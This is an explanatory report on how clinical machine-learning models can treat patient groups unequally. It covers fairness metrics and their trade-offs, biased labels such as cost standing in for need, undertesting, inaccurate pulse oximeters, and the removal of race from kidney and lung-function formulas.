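# Bias in clinical machine-learning models and whether explanation tools can reveal it

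## How clinical prediction models work and what bias in them means

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained computer model that turns data about a patient into a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation. These models range from point scores that a doctor can add up by hand to neural networks that read X-rays. Health systems use them to detect disease, to decide who should see a specialist sooner and to choose patients for preventive programmes. Researchers have found that many models make more errors, or more harmful ones, for some groups of patients than for others. These are often groups that already receive worse care, such as Black patients, women and people with low incomes. A neural network can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, so a model built to find disease might be using race as a cue. Explanation tools are meant to show why a model gave a particular output,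 and people hope that they will expose such cues.

### From patient data to a decision

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that the patient will develop it. The inputs vary a lot. One of their examples is a regression formula that uses demographic, clinical and laboratory measurements to estimate the probability that a patient having surgery for an obstructing colon cancer will end up with a permanent stoma. Another is a neural network that uses an electrocardiogram showing a normal rhythm to estimate the probability of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder.

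To build a model, developers collect the records of past patients, each with a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict. The training procedure repeatedly computes a score for each patient, compares it with the label, and adjusts the model's internal weights to bring the next scores closer. The model therefore learns to predict the label rather than the illness itself, even if the label is wrong or stands in for something else. For example, a US programme used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care, so its model learned to predict cost.

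Deep networks are harder to inspect than regression formulas, in which each input has a weight that anyone can read. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examines a common design for chest X-rays. Successive layers reduce the image to 1,024 numbers, and a final layer weights and adds these numbers to produce a score. None of the 1,024 numbers is labelled with what it represents. One may respond to fluid around the lung, and another to a mixture of bone, tissue and exposure settings that has no name.

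Clinics usually use a threshold to turn a model's score into a decision. ADNEX, a model for women with an ovarian tumour, estimates the probability that the tumour is malignant, and a common recommendation is advanced surgery at 10% or above. The 10% figure reflects a judgement about acceptable harm. Van Calster and colleagues explain that it means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every cancer operated on. They report that clinicians in different countries would accept thresholds from 5% to 40%. The same scores can therefore lead to quite different errors, depending on the threshold a clinic chooses.

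### Measuring errors in two groups

An invented example shows how the standard measures behave. A model scores two groups of 1,000 patients each for a disease. In Group A, 300 patients have the disease, and in Group B, 200 do. Every patient gets a score of either 60% or 10%, and the clinic flags anyone at 30% or above. In Group A, 400 patients score 60%, of whom 240 are ill, and 600 score 10%, of whom 60 are ill. In Group B, 200 patients score 60%, of whom 120 are ill, and 800 score 10%, of whom 80 are ill.

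| Measure | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 300/1,000 = 30% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate (ill patients whom the model flags) | 240/300 = 80% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False negative rate (ill patients whom it misses) | 60/300 = 20% | 80/200 = 40% |
| False positive rate (healthy patients whom it flags) | 160/700 = 23% | 80/800 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value (flagged patients who are ill) | 240/400 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
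| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random ranking corresponds to 0.5 and perfect ranking to 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss serious errors in the probabilities themselves. The ADNEX model had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

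That would be a failure of calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the disease, so that about 20 in 100 patients who score 20% have it. The invented model is perfectly calibrated in both groups because 60% of the patients who score 60% are ill, as are 10% of those who score 10%.

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients in a group whom the model calls healthy. Here it equals the false negative rate, so it is 20% in Group A and 40% in Group B. Papers on chest X-rays often compute it as a false positive rate instead. For example, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models to predict the label "no finding", so an ill patient whom the model calls healthy is a false positive.

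A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on a stated error measure, so its size and direction depend on the measure chosen. In the invented model, the underdiagnosis rate is 20 percentage points higher for Group B, and the false alarm rate is 13 points higher for Group A. Positive predictive value is the same for both groups.

### Fairness definitions and why they conflict

Three definitions of fairness come up often. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it as a better alternative to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. Calibration within groups requires a given score to mean the same risk for patients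 in every group. The invented model is calibrated within groups but fails demographic parity and equalized odds.

Suppose its developers decide that missing 40% of the ill patients in Group B is unacceptable, and build a second model that flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in both groups. Equalized odds now holds. But the model flags 240 ill and 140 healthy patients in Group A, and 160 ill and 160 healthy patients in Group B. A flagged patient therefore has a 63% chance of disease in Group A and a 50% chance in Group B. If the model gives every flagged patient the same risk score, the most accurate score is 57%, which is too low for Group A and too high for Group B.

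No cleverer adjustment gets round this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, was studying software that predicts reoffending for US courts when she set out the relation between the quantities. With p for prevalence, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is 0.43 in Group A and 0.25 in Group B, so if the two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 20% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 23% in Group A and 13% in Group B. Developers can settle for equality on two of the three measures, a compromise that *Fairness Metrics* (2020) examines.

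Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores without a threshold. If a model is calibrated within a group, the scores in that group add up to the number of ill patients. If x is the average score of the ill patients and y is the average score of the healthy ones, then ill = ill × x + healthy × y, so y/(1 − x) = ill/healthy. In Group A of the first model, x is 0.50 and y is 0.21; in Group B, they are 0.40 and 0.15. The two groups could share the same x and y only if they had the same ratio of ill to healthy patients, or if prediction were perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly satisfying all the conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

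Whether an accurate model is calibrated in both groups or has equal error rates depends on how the groups differ, according to Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If the same findings carry the same risk in everyone, but one group has more people with worrying findings, the best possible model is calibrated in both groups and has unequal error rates, like the first invented model. If the disease looks identical in both groups but is more common in one, a model without access to group membership has equal error rates and misstates the risk, like the second. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness even when the data represent the population well.

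The theorem is a good reason not to treat every gap as a defect in the model, but gaps still matter, because the 80 ill patients in Group B whom the first model misses go untreated whatever the statistical explanation. The theorem also does not imply that a gap must be as large as 20 points, and Hardt and colleagues note that equalized odds gets easier to satisfy as a model gets more accurate.

A different problem with demographic parity is that it can require a clinic to treat the wrong people. The first model flags 400 patients in Group A and 200 in Group B. To flag 300 in each, the clinic would have to drop 100 patients with a 60% risk and add 100 with a 10% risk. It would miss about 60 ill patients it had previously flagged and catch about 10 new ones, for the same total number of flags. Even a perfect model would violate parity, because it would flag only the patients who are ill, 300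 in Group A and 200 in Group B. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* instead uses the difference in flag rates to check that a model has picked up a real difference in prevalence, since depression and anxiety around childbirth are more common among Black patients than among non-Hispanic white patients.

Parity can still be a reasonable criterion when the labels are untrustworthy. Error rates are calculated from the labels, so a patient whose illness was never recorded counts as healthy. If doctors have missed the disease more often in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will score well on equalized odds. For this reason *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, a study of a survival model, advises against error-rate criteria when the outcome may be biased, and describes parity as important when a dataset has known historical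 biases.

### What recorded race measures

All these comparisons need data on which group each patient belongs to. US hospitals routinely record race and ethnicity, but Denmark prohibits or tightly restricts collecting them (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*), so some of these analyses are hard to do there.

*Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, defines race as a sociopolitical construct that varies with history and place. Self-reported race records which category on a form a person identifies with, not their biology. The sickle cell trait, for instance, follows the global distribution of malaria and occurs in people of various racial categories, although many Americans think of sickle cell disease as a Black disease. Race does track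 differences in how people live and are treated, such as income and discrimination, that affect health. The National Academies therefore consider racial categories useful for finding disparities but unsuitable as a stand-in for unmeasured biology.

The race listed in a medical record can also be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the medical record with what 4,333 parents in three Michigan health systems said their child's race was. The two matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the system. Merging the options into five or six broad categories raised the match to between 79% and 88%. Nearly all the children recorded as Black were Black according to their parents, but 9% to 29% of the children whose parents called them Black were not recorded as Black. A fairness gap computed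 from such data compares partly mixed groups, which will often make a true difference look smaller. Freed and colleagues warn that these errors can also produce apparent differences where none exist.

### Bias, shortcuts and reliance

Researchers use the word "bias" in at least two ways. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define it as any difference in performance between groups, which would make the first invented model biased. Chakradeo and colleagues, in their glossary, reserve it for systematic error, where predictions consistently deviate from the truth. The narrower sense is more useful because "disparity" already means a measured difference of any origin. In this sense, the first model's scores are unbiased, although it has a disparity in underdiagnosis. The Framingham Offspring Risk Score, a formula for predicting type 2 diabetes, is a clearer case of bias because it tended to underestimate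 the risk of Black people and overestimate that of white people.

A model can go wrong by learning a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the medical sign the model is supposed to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their position instead of their shape. The paper also describes a pneumonia model that could identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. It combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make decent predictions without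 learning much about pneumonia, and it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

Ordinary testing does not detect the shortcut. Developers usually test the model on patients set aside from their own data, and the shortcut works on those patients too, so it raises the AUROC.

A model can use race, sex or age as a shortcut, just as it can use the metal token. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) warn in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* that this can happen even when nobody gives the model the attribute as an input. In MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, the label "no finding" applies to 38% of scans from Black patients and 31% of scans from white patients, according to Glocker and colleagues. A model that detected race from the image could gain a little accuracy by predicting "no finding" more often for Black patients, but it would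 then miss more of the Black patients who are ill.

A model can encode an attribute without relying on it. It encodes the attribute if someone can predict the attribute from the model's internal numbers. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. The model relies on the attribute if that information changes its output. Glocker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that sorts objects by colour. A probe may identify every object's shape perfectly from the model's internal features, even though the final layer does not use shape to produce the answer. A model must encode an attribute to rely on it, but encoding alone does not show that it does. Glocker and colleagues therefore compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

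A fairness gap does not prove that a model relies on a demographic shortcut, because a difference in disease prevalence between groups can produce a gap even when the model uses no shortcut. Evidence of reliance has to show what influences the model's output. Developers offer explanation tools as a source of this evidence, including heat maps over an X-ray, scores for each entry in a patient's record, altered images, and written reasoning. This report examines whether any of these tools can show that a model relies on a demographic shortcut.

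## How unequal care enters the data a model learns from

A model can treat groups unequally without using any shortcut. If doctors have given one group less care for the same illness, that group's records understate how ill its members are, and a model trained on them repeats the error. The label may measure the care patients received instead of the care they needed. A disease may be missing from the record because doctors did not test for it. Instruments may be less accurate for some patients, and poorer patients may have less information on file.

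### A label that measures spending

The best-documented example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Such software is usually proprietary, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes. Their sample, from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

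The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It excluded race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If their score was above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

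At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

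The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. The paper's proposed explanations include barriers such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and mistrust of the health system.

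To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are not the share of Black patients who get help. The simulation also used illnesses that patients turned out to have, and a model would not have this information in advance, so 46.5% measures the disparity and does not predict what a better model would achieve.

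A separate experiment gives a better idea of the effect a new label can have. The researchers trained three models in the same way, without race as an input. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. They then examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

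| Label | Share of all costs in this top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in it | Black patients in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it identified as high-risk. The new model was better at finding ill patients, though it missed more of those with high costs. That is a reasonable trade-off for a programme meant to help ill people.

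Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training procedure but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

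### How an accurate model can allocate care unequally

A simple formula describes the mechanism. Let N be the cost of the care a patient needs in a year, G the patient's group, and Y the spending that the insurer records:

Y = s(G) × N

Here s(G) is the share of needed care that members of group G receive. Suppose it is 90% in Group A and 60% in Group B, and that two equally ill patients, one from each group, each need $10,000 of care a year. Last year the insurer paid $9,000 for the patient in Group A and $6,000 for the patient in Group B. If their access to care stays the same, the insurer will pay the same amounts next year. A model that predicts next year's spending from last year's will be exactly right about both patients.

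If the programme accepts patients with predicted costs of at least $8,000, only the patient in Group A gets in. Patients in Group A qualify if they need at least $8,889 of care, but patients in Group B must need at least $13,333, which is 50% more.

This problem appears only when someone compares the model's scores with a separate measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions and laboratory results. Checking the model against its own label would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts spending perfectly in both groups.

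Leaving race out does not help either, because last year's spending already reflects s(G). A model with less information could be fairer. If it used only diagnoses, and doctors had recorded these equally well in both groups, it would predict the same cost for both patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects who gets into the care-management programme. It recommends that developers of models with a biased label drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, higher values go with a higher recorded label but a lower true need, or the reverse.

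Developers also need a way to tell which label is distorted. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes AEquity, a metric based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. The paper reports that when AEquity was tried on the three labels in the table above, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one.

### Diseases that doctors did not test for

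Many labels come from test results, and developers often count untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when doctors test one group less than another. If the decision to test depends only on a patient's group G and on characteristics x that the model can see, then:

P(recorded as ill | x, G) = P(tested | x, G) × P(ill | x, G)

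Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 80 of them in Group A and 50 in Group B. The records then contain 80 infections in Group A and 50 in Group B, and a model trained on them could underestimate the risk in Group B. The same records would also understate the accuracy of a perfect model. If it flagged all 100 infected people in each group, 20 of its correct flags in Group A and 50 in Group B would count as false alarms.

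A model can rank patients in two groups equally well even when doctors test one group less. Chang and colleagues proved that this happens when the groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, because the model cannot tell them apart. In simulations where one group had a higher risk, testing that group too little widened the gap in AUROC, while testing the lower-risk group too little left the gap at 0.01 or less. These results apply only to ranking, and missing cases can still make the predicted probabilities too low.

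A gap can also appear when a disease causes different symptoms in two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. If doctors decide whom to test by the symptoms typical of men, they will miss heart attacks in women with other symptoms, and the model will learn that those symptoms are harmless.

Measured racial differences in testing depend on how researchers compare patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) analysed emergency visits at two US teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, whose records make up the widely used MIMIC-IV dataset, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. When the researchers matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency), the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients also had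 more blood cultures, which doctors use to diagnose serious infections (10.3% against 9.5%), but Black patients had more troponin tests, which check for heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%).

These gaps are fairly small, and the study cannot establish whether doctors tested one group too little or the other too much. But it shows that the direction of the bias can vary between labels, even within one hospital.

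Developers could instead train only on patients whom doctors tested, but this can be worse. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three networks on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients who had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The networks predicted which patients would then receive a stent or bypass surgery, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers also checked the networks' scores against major cardiac events over the next 30 days in patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

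This happens because doctors use information the network lacks. They rarely send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation unless something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. The patients they do send despite a normal-looking ECG can therefore have a high risk of disease. The network learns this pattern and applies it to everyone else, for whom it is false. The formula above assumes that testing depends only on the model's inputs, which is not true here.

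The change of outcome could explain part of the drop, since needing a stent is not the same as having a cardiac event. But models trained to detect types of heart attack that are more visible on an ECG predicted cardiac events in the same untested patients with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Schubert and colleagues did not compare racial groups or sexes, but their mechanism would create a disparity if doctors were more selective about testing one group than another.

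### Measurements that are less accurate for some patients

Even when doctors test everyone, the test may work less well for some groups. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment affects the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken at almost the same time. Doctors usually find a reading of 92% to 96% acceptable. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second sample from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

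The patients were ill enough to need arterial blood tests, so the rates may differ in healthier people. Recorded race is also only a rough guide to skin colour. But the gap was large in both samples.

Pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen levels more for Black patients, on average. Collecting more records does not remove this error, because the error does not average out to zero. A model that uses the reading as an input will underestimate how ill some Black patients are. If developers also use the reading to define the label, such as "oxygen below 90%", testing the model against that label will not reveal the mistake. Developers could give the model each patient's race to help it correct the readings, but this raises the same dispute as race-adjusted formulas.

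Heart attacks in women are a similar case. Doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from troponin, and healthy women tend to have lower levels than healthy men, so a single threshold for both sexes misses more women. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, studied 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks. They replaced the standard test and its single threshold with a more sensitive test that had a separate threshold for each sex. The share of women with a diagnosis rose from 11% to 22%, and the share of men from 19% to 21%. A model trained on the older diagnoses would have learned that women in this group had heart attacks about half as often as they really did. Because the study changed the test and the thresholds together, the figures do not show how much each contributed.

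A better label can also reduce an unexplained disparity. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the standard grading system, which is decades old, may miss some of the damage. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade. The network's score accounted for 43% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, compared with 9% for the standard grade.

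This suggests that much of the unexplained pain has a cause visible in the X-ray. That matters for treatment because surgeons consider the severity of the damage when deciding whom to offer a knee replacement. However, the network could also have accounted for part of the gap by using race as a shortcut, predicting more pain whenever it recognised a Black patient. The medical interpretation therefore depends on showing that the network responds to damage in the knee. Reported pain is also an imperfect label, since it can reflect things other than the joint.

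### Thinner records for poorer patients

Patients who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses, tests and prescriptions on file. A model may then treat missing information as a sign of good health. It may also learn to predict who uses health care instead of who is ill. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is clinically relevant to stroke, but patients who have them on record are those who go to the doctor. Insurance type and postcode can also act as proxies for income, even if nobody records what a patient earns.

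*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models for intensive care deaths, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks all performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status. In *Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care*, Juhn, Ryu and colleagues (2022) tested models that predicted asthma attacks in children, using data about families' homes to estimate their socioeconomic status. For one model, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 35% higher in the poorest quarter of children than in the rest. Asthma severity was missing from 41% of the poorer children's records and 24% of the others'. Among children who met the criteria for asthma, 12% of the poorer ones had no diagnosis, compared with 9.8% of the others.

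The missing information is a plausible cause of the extra errors, but the study did not prove it. Poorer children's asthma may also be harder to predict for other reasons, such as changes in housing or irregular access to medication. If so, filling in the records would only partly close the gap.

Health systems also spend less on poorer, rural and less-educated patients than on others with the same conditions, according to Obermeyer's written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024). An algorithm that predicts costs would therefore rank these patients too low, as one did with Black patients.

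### Whether practice has changed

In the same testimony, more than four years after the *Science* paper, Obermeyer told senators that many of the biased algorithms he had studied were still in use. He added that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

Not all hospitals check their predictive models for accuracy and bias. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey from 2023 and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 61% had checked their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. A reporter told the Missouri radio station KBIA (2025) that the second most common use was finding high-risk patients who need follow-up after leaving hospital. The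 algorithm in the 2019 paper used cost as its label for a similar task.

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on more people with a wider range of skin tones. Better devices would improve future records, but models trained on older records would still learn from the faulty readings.

Obermeyer argues that buyers and regulators can find label bias without "opening the black box" by requiring developers to state exactly what an algorithm predicts, then testing those predictions on independent data, overall and within each group. This would probably have revealed the cost algorithm's bias, because anyone with the patients' health records could have measured the gap between its scores and their illness. However, the test needs a measure of illness that does not share the label's bias, which is hard to get when doctors never tested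 the patients or the instrument gave wrong readings.

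## When using race or sex in a prediction is justified

Even a perfect explanation tool could only show that a model uses a patient's race or sex. People would still have to decide whether it should. Doctors have argued for years about whether simple formulas should include race as an explicit input. Several of these formulas no longer include it, and researchers have measured or projected how the change affects patients.

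### One patient under two kidney formulas

Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood, so a high creatinine level suggests they are working badly. Laboratories use an equation to convert the level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. In early studies, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other people with the same measured filtration rate. The equation's developers therefore added a race term that raised the estimate for Black patients.

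For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 CKD-EPI formula, named after the research group behind it, is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 (if he is Black)

In 2021 the group refitted the formula without race:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

A 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.5 has an estimated kidney filtration rate of 21.4 under the 2009 formula, which multiplies the result by 1.159 for Black patients, and 19.8 under the 2021 formula, which doesn't use race. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, US patients can begin to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls below 20. Under the new formula, he can start now. Under the old one, his creatinine would first have had to rise to about 3.7, although a white man of the same age with a creatinine of 3.5 would have scored 18.4 and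 already qualified.

The old formula was not entirely wrong, though. The developers compared estimates from several versions with directly measured filtration rates in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median errors in eGFR units.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
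| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, without race but with a second blood marker, cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Refitting the formula without race more than doubled the gap between the groups' median errors, from about 3 to about 7.5, but closed the gap in the share of estimates that fell within 30% of the true value. That share was 85% for Black participants and 90% for others under the 2009 formula, and 87% for both under the 2021 formula. The 2009 formula tended to make Black patients look healthier than they were, while the 2021 formula tends to make them look sicker, which can lead to earlier treatment.

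Removing race from the kidney-function formula can also cause harm. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* warns that a diagnosis of more advanced kidney disease may stop someone from donating a kidney or having certain scans. People who are not Black risk a missed or later diagnosis. The developers projected that the new formula would raise the prevalence of chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% among Black adults in the US and lower it from 11.7% to 10.3% among other US adults.

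### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, banned race-based eGFR formulas in July 2022. In January 2023 it began restoring the waiting time that Black patients had lost (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). More than 21,000 patients regained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off.

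Oza (2026) reports in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* that other patients' odds of a transplant did not fall over the same period. An editorial published with the study took this as evidence against "zero-sum concerns", but Rohan Khazanchi, one of the study's authors, cautioned that more kidneys may have become available. His caution seems right, because when one patient moves up a waiting list, others move down, and a growing supply of kidneys can hide their loss. Their loss does not make the correction unfair, since the old formula had delayed the patients who moved up.

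Only 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital, of whom 109 received extra time and 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to prove their case. Patients who saw a doctor regularly are more likely to have old blood tests on file, so the remedy favours people who already had better access to care.

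### Lung tests, jobs and surgery

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out. Doctors compare the result with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and until recently often of the same race. The race-specific equations gave lower expected values for Black patients, so their low readings were more likely to count as normal. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation, GLI Global, for everyone. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that this equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones.

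Researchers project that a complete switch in the US would increase findings of impairment in which the lungs are small but the airways are not blocked by 141% among Black people and reduce them by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. But about 750,000 more Black adults would fail the lung standard for firefighters, and 1.27 million white adults would newly pass it. Most of these people will never apply for the job, so these figures overstate the number of careers affected.

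Using race-neutral equations to interpret lung tests could also change cancer treatment. In one experiment, surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung tumour when they used these equations. Some patients could miss a cure as a result, while others could avoid an operation that their lungs could not tolerate.

It is still unclear whether race-neutral or race-based equations classify patients better. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, say that race-neutral equations predict symptoms and hospital admissions better. However, an analysis of data from 369,077 people found almost no difference in how well the two rank patients by risk. The measure equivalent to AUROC changed by at most 0.011. At the usual cutoff, the race-neutral equation identified more of the Black patients who were ill, but it also wrongly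 flagged more of those who were not.

One way to test this is to see whether the newly "abnormal" patients get worse. Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, did this with records from a Boston hospital. In 110 Black patients, FEV1, the air a person can force out in one second, was normal under the old equation but abnormal under the new one. Their FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.59% in Black patients who were normal under both equations and 1.89% in those who were abnormal under both. A faster decline would be expected if the old equation had been missing disease, but the differences were not statistically significant. The total volume of air the patients could breathe out showed no such pattern.

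### Where the change stands

In late 2026, the removal of race from clinical tools is well under way but incomplete. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. But US health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney formula unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026), and *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* reports that a European federation of laboratory medicine opposes the formula. A study cited in the trade magazine For The Record found 48 clinical calculators with a race input, of which only seven had dropped it.

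Lung tests are harder to change because laws and compensation schemes refer to them. In July 2025, Khazanchi and colleagues reported that three US federal agencies still required race-based equations in some programmes. The American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment, which most states use for workers' compensation, also still recommended them, although its editors had approved a change.

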